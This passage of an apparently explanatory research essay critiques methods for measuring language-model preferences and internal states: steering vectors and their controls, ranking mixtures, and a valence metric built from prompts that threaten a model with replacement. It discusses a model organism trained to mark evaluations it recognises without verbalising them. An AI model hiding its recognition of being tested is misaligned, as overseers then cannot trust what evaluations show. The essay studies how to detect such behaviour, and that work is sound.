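The same paper includes a stricter test, in which the researchers knew what a successful intervention should do. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track the state of a small mathematical system and write it down after every move. Then they changed the internal value of one state and left the written text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the altered value 80% of the time in one system and 91% in another. It did so only about 2% of the time after edits with the same number of dimensions in random or unrelated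 directions. When the researchers kept the altered state and changed the next move, the model's result changed to match. The edit had therefore changed a value the model used in later computation, rather than pushing it towards one fixed answer. The equivalent check for a preference is to swap the option letters after steering and see whether the model's chosen letter changes too.

An implanted preference tests for the opposite error, failing to detect a real preference. A researcher can train a copy of the model to prefer one kind of task, using wording that does not appear in the measure, and then check whether the measure detects the preference with the right sign. Copies trained to different degrees would also show whether the score grows with the strength of the preference.

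Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built this kind of control for another property, whether a model recognises that a prompt is part of an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention this in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each prompt, and they could test other measures against these labels. When the instructions stated that the prompt was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers.

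Their results also show that training can implant a different state from the intended one. The trained state was narrower than "recognises an evaluation": the sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the text looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts where it had expressed suspicion that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). A researcher who tries to implant a preference for continuing might similarly produce a preference for long answers, and would have to check which one the model had acquired.

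### A share that rises from 0.60 to 0.86

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector meant to make a model more willing to continue its tasks, and a typical prompt gives the same readings as the earlier example of selective loss. The probability of the "continue" set stays at 0.30 and that of the "stop" set falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so the share for continuing rises from 0.60 to 0.86 and the log-odds rise by 1.39.

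The raw values already give reason for caution, because the "continue" words gained no probability and 0.15 went to unclassified tokens. If steering had moved probability from one set to the other, a would be about 0.43 and b about 0.07, with m still at 0.50. The table gives invented results for the other controls.

| Control | Result | What a change in preference would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options, both assignments | Log-odds for continuing rise by 0.20 | A rise near 1.4 |
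| "Resume" or "halt" as the answers | Log-odds rise by 0.30 | A rise near 1.4 |
| "Continue" or "stop" with nothing at stake | Log-odds rise by 1.10 | Little or no change |
| 200 random vectors of equal size | Largest rise 0.45 | Rises well below 1.39 |
| Copy of the model trained to prefer continuing, lettered options | Log-odds 1.60 higher than in the original | Clearly higher log-odds |
| Full written replies | 60% favour continuing before, 63% after | About 86% after |

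With lettered options, steering raises the log-odds of "A" over "B" from 0.90 to 1.10 when continuing is Option A, and lowers them from 0.10 to −0.10 when continuing is Option B. By the swap calculation, steering increases the advantage of continuing from 0.40 to 0.60 and leaves the advantage of the letter "A" unchanged at 0.50.

None of the 200 random vectors came close to 1.39, which taken alone would make the original finding look strong. This shows that the vector has a specific effect, but not what that effect is. The question with nothing at stake is more informative, because about four fifths of the shift appears even when both words lead to the same outcome. A model that had come to prefer continuing might also favour the word itself, so this result alone does not rule out a preference. But most of the shift disappears when letters or synonyms replace the original words. The trained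 copy shows that the lettered format could have detected a large change if there had been one.

The remaining shift is 0.20, and its uncertainty depends on how much the shift varies between prompts. Suppose the shifts across 40 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.90. The standard error is then 0.90 / √40 = 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.49. Measuring one prompt 1,000 times would give a far smaller standard error, perhaps close to zero on a stable local model, but would not show how the shift varies across the other 39 prompts.

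Even this interval is too narrow if the 40 prompts are five wordings each of eight tasks, because wordings of the same task tend to give similar results. The researcher should then average the shifts within each task and treat the eight averages as the data. If these have a standard deviation of 0.80, the standard error is 0.28 and the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.87.

Steering made the model much less likely to begin its answer with "stop", but the experiment provides no good evidence that the model's preference changed. A modest change in either direction remains possible. There would be good evidence of a change if letters and synonyms had both given shifts near 1.4, the question with nothing at stake had given almost no shift, and about 86% of written replies had favoured continuing.

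Mixed results would support narrower claims. If the lettered log-odds rose by 1.4 but the written replies stayed at 60%, steering would have changed how the model answers forced choices and little else. If the written replies rose to 86% but the lettered log-odds did not change, the researcher would check the trained copy first, because the letters might not reflect that model's preferences.

### More than one ordering behind an average

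Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied several of these controls on a large scale. Seven models with public weights compared 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. For each task, the models judged all 1,225 pairs in both orders and under four versions of the prompt. The versions used two phrasings, each with and without a role such as professional comedian, though a role arguably changes more than the wording. Random letters labelled the options instead of the usual "A" and "B". The researchers counted sampled choices instead of reading log-probabilities.

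They then tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. Under any such ranking, a model that chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, must choose X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

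Mixing prompts or orders can produce such cycles artificially, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The violations still exceeded what a single noisy ranking would produce in every model and task, though sometimes by a tiny amount, as with Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

They did not test the effect of the letters separately. Their published algorithm draws two letters once for each pair, before it varies the prompt and the order. If each item keeps its letter throughout, a bias toward certain letters adds a fixed error to that pair, and neither more samples nor a reversed order removes it. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 0.4 in log-odds and Y to Z by 0.4, and so prefers X to Z by 0.8. If the letters drawn for X and Z put X at a disadvantage of 1.0, the measured value becomes −0.2 and Z appears to beat X. The model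 would then show a cycle under all eight conditions, even though it has a single ranking. Swapping the letters within each pair would prevent this.

Chawla and colleagues have other evidence that a letter bias cannot easily explain. They fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings:

P(X over Y) = Σ π(k) × P(X over Y under ranking k),

where π(k) is the proportion of answers that come from ranking k. They also allowed for some answers at random. When they held out whole pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases. Letters drawn independently for each pair would not help to predict a held-out pair. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

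The researchers also ran a positive control on their statistics by generating artificial data with known rankings and trying to recover them. This worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas is 4.89, close to the method's maximum of five, so its exact value deserves little weight.

The same averaged score can therefore describe very different models. A share of 0.60 may mean that the model leans slightly towards continuing every time, or that 60% of its answers come from a ranking under which it continues 90% of the time and 40% from a ranking under which it continues 15% of the time (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60). A token readout gives only the sum, and repeated readings of one pair cannot separate its parts. Chawla and colleagues could attempt this separation only because they had all 1,225 pairs.

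This also makes steering results harder to interpret. If a vector changes the proportions from 60 and 40 percent to 95 and 5 percent, the share rises to 0.86 although neither ranking has changed. All the controls in the table could give results consistent with a change in preference, and in one sense the preference has changed, because the model now chooses to continue more often. But the vector would have selected a tendency the model already had, and another prompt might select the other one.

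A fitted ranking does not necessarily reflect a model's values, since mixtures of rankings also appeared for questions of fact. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues regard this as structured confusion. They acknowledge that no evidence outside the choice data has yet confirmed the rankings they inferred.

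### An audit of a valence metric

Researchers also compare word lists inside a model's layers, before any answer appears. In 2026, one group proposed a valence metric intended to show whether a model is flourishing or in distress without relying on the model's own reports. Like a preference ratio, the metric depends on comparing two word lists.

The words come from the Jacobian lens, a method that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026. Activations in a middle layer do not correspond directly to words. The lens therefore estimates how a small change in them affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 text samples. If h is the activation, J the matrix of average effects and W the matrix that turns the final layer into logits, then

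lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

This scores every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The paper calls the lens imperfect, in part because its basic form, for example, covers only single-token words.

The valence researchers wrote 105 tasks and placed a positive, neutral or distressed framing sentence before each. Positive framings stressed low stakes and plenty of time, and distressed ones threatened the model with deprecation or replacement if it did not complete the task. Each framing came with four versions of the user's mood (positive, neutral, negative or unmentioned), for a total of 1,260 prompts (105 × 3 × 4). The main tests used Gemma 3 4B. At every token of the framing sentence, in layers 13 to 22, the researchers checked the lens's ten highest-scoring words for words from a flourishing list and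 a distress list. The metric is the flourishing score minus the distress score. With thresholds on the two scores, the metric assigned 86.7% of prompts to the correct framing.

The researchers fixed the word lists before running the dataset, and taking the top 5, 15 or 20 words instead of 10 made no significant difference. To test whether the lens was only repeating the prompt, they separated the words that appeared in the prompt from those that did not. The new words outnumbered the copied ones by 984 to 1 on average. The distress score was also higher when the threat was aimed at the model than at the user or a third party, and a threat to the model had about 15 times the effect of the user's bad mood.

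They also moved the lens's output along a valence direction, obtained by comparing positive and distressed prompts, and along 200 random directions. They report with 99.5% confidence that the change in the metric was due to the valence direction. That figure would follow if the valence direction beat all 200 random ones, because 1/201 is about 0.005. But they edited the word scores from which the metric takes its top ten, so raising the scores of flourishing words will put more of them in the top ten. The test confirms that the count responds to its own input, but it does not show that the direction affects anything the model does. A harder test would compare the valence direction with other structured directions, such as the difference between prompts with and without a deadline.

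The researchers concede that distress may have looked like the stronger signal because the distress list is longer than the flourishing list. Distressed prompts contained 34.6 distress words on average, and flourishing prompts contained 23.8 flourishing words. If all the words were equally likely to appear, a distress list 1.45 times as long would be enough to produce that ratio. A constant advantage for one list does less harm to the classification of prompts, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the data, but it matters for any claim that a model is more distressed than content.

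The metric's layers were chosen partly because words from the lists were most frequent there, and partly because those layers identified flourishing prompts well. Some of the metric's success may therefore reflect this selection. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test of lens word lists by choosing the layers without using the labels. They also scored a list of control words.

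Their results suggest that a word list can do much worse when the label is a state of the model rather than a category of prompt. They measured success by the probability that a prompt with the section sign scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The median over four sets of prompts was 0.531 with one word list and 0.717 with a longer one, using the best of 22 ways of scoring the words. In one set, the opening word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with a score of 0.973, so a measure could have done well there without detecting recognition of an evaluation. These figures do not carry over to valence, which is a different property from evaluation awareness, but they show why it is worth testing a measure against a known state.

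The number of prompts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activations at the framing sentence cannot depend on a task that comes after it. Putting the same sentence before 105 tasks gives the same reading 105 times. The uncertainty therefore depends on how many different framing and mood sentences the set contains. Accuracy will also look too high if the same sentence appears in both the data used to fit the thresholds and the data used to test them.

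The comparison with self-reports has a related weakness. On a smaller set of 120 prompts built from ten tasks, the metric matched the framing 73.6% of the time in Gemma, compared with 43.6% for the model's own one-word reports. The figures were 63.6% and 30.0% in Mistral Small 24B, and 76.4% and 50.0% in Qwen 3.6 27B. However, the researchers had fitted the metric's thresholds to recover the framing and had not adjusted the self-reports in this way. A model that reads a threat and answers "neutral" also counts as wrong, although its answer may be accurate. The figures show that the metric identifies the kind of prompt better than self-reports do, but not that it better identifies the model's state.

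The largest open question is whether the words describe the model's state or the prompt's topic. To process a sentence about being replaced, a model has to represent failure and danger, so related words could reach the top ten even after words copied from the prompt are removed. Models also seem to represent emotional tone quite generally. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used model-written texts to extract emotion directions from two small open models. The main axis of variation correlated with valence at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. This axis could equally represent the feelings of a character in a story or a state of the model.

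The higher score for threats against the model is some evidence against a pure topic effect, because all the threats have a similar subject. But changing the target changes the wording, and threats addressed to "you" may occur in different kinds of text from those addressed to a third person. The paper that introduced the lens found that, after chat training, reactions such as empathy and safety concerns appear while the model is still reading the user's message. The lists may well contain reactions as well as descriptions, but a distress word could be a response to the user's situation. The valence signal is strongest at the end of the framing sentence and weak by the end of the prompt. This pattern fits a description of the sentence at least as well as it fits a lasting state.

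Two further prompts could help separate these explanations. A sentence such as "Nobody is going to delete or replace you" keeps the topic and removes the threat. Asking the model to translate a passage from a novel in which an AI is threatened keeps nearly all the words but directs the threat at a character instead of the model. If the distress score stays high in both cases, the metric mostly follows the topic. If it falls, the next test would be whether the score predicts a choice, such as leaving the conversation, when the answer options contain no emotional words.
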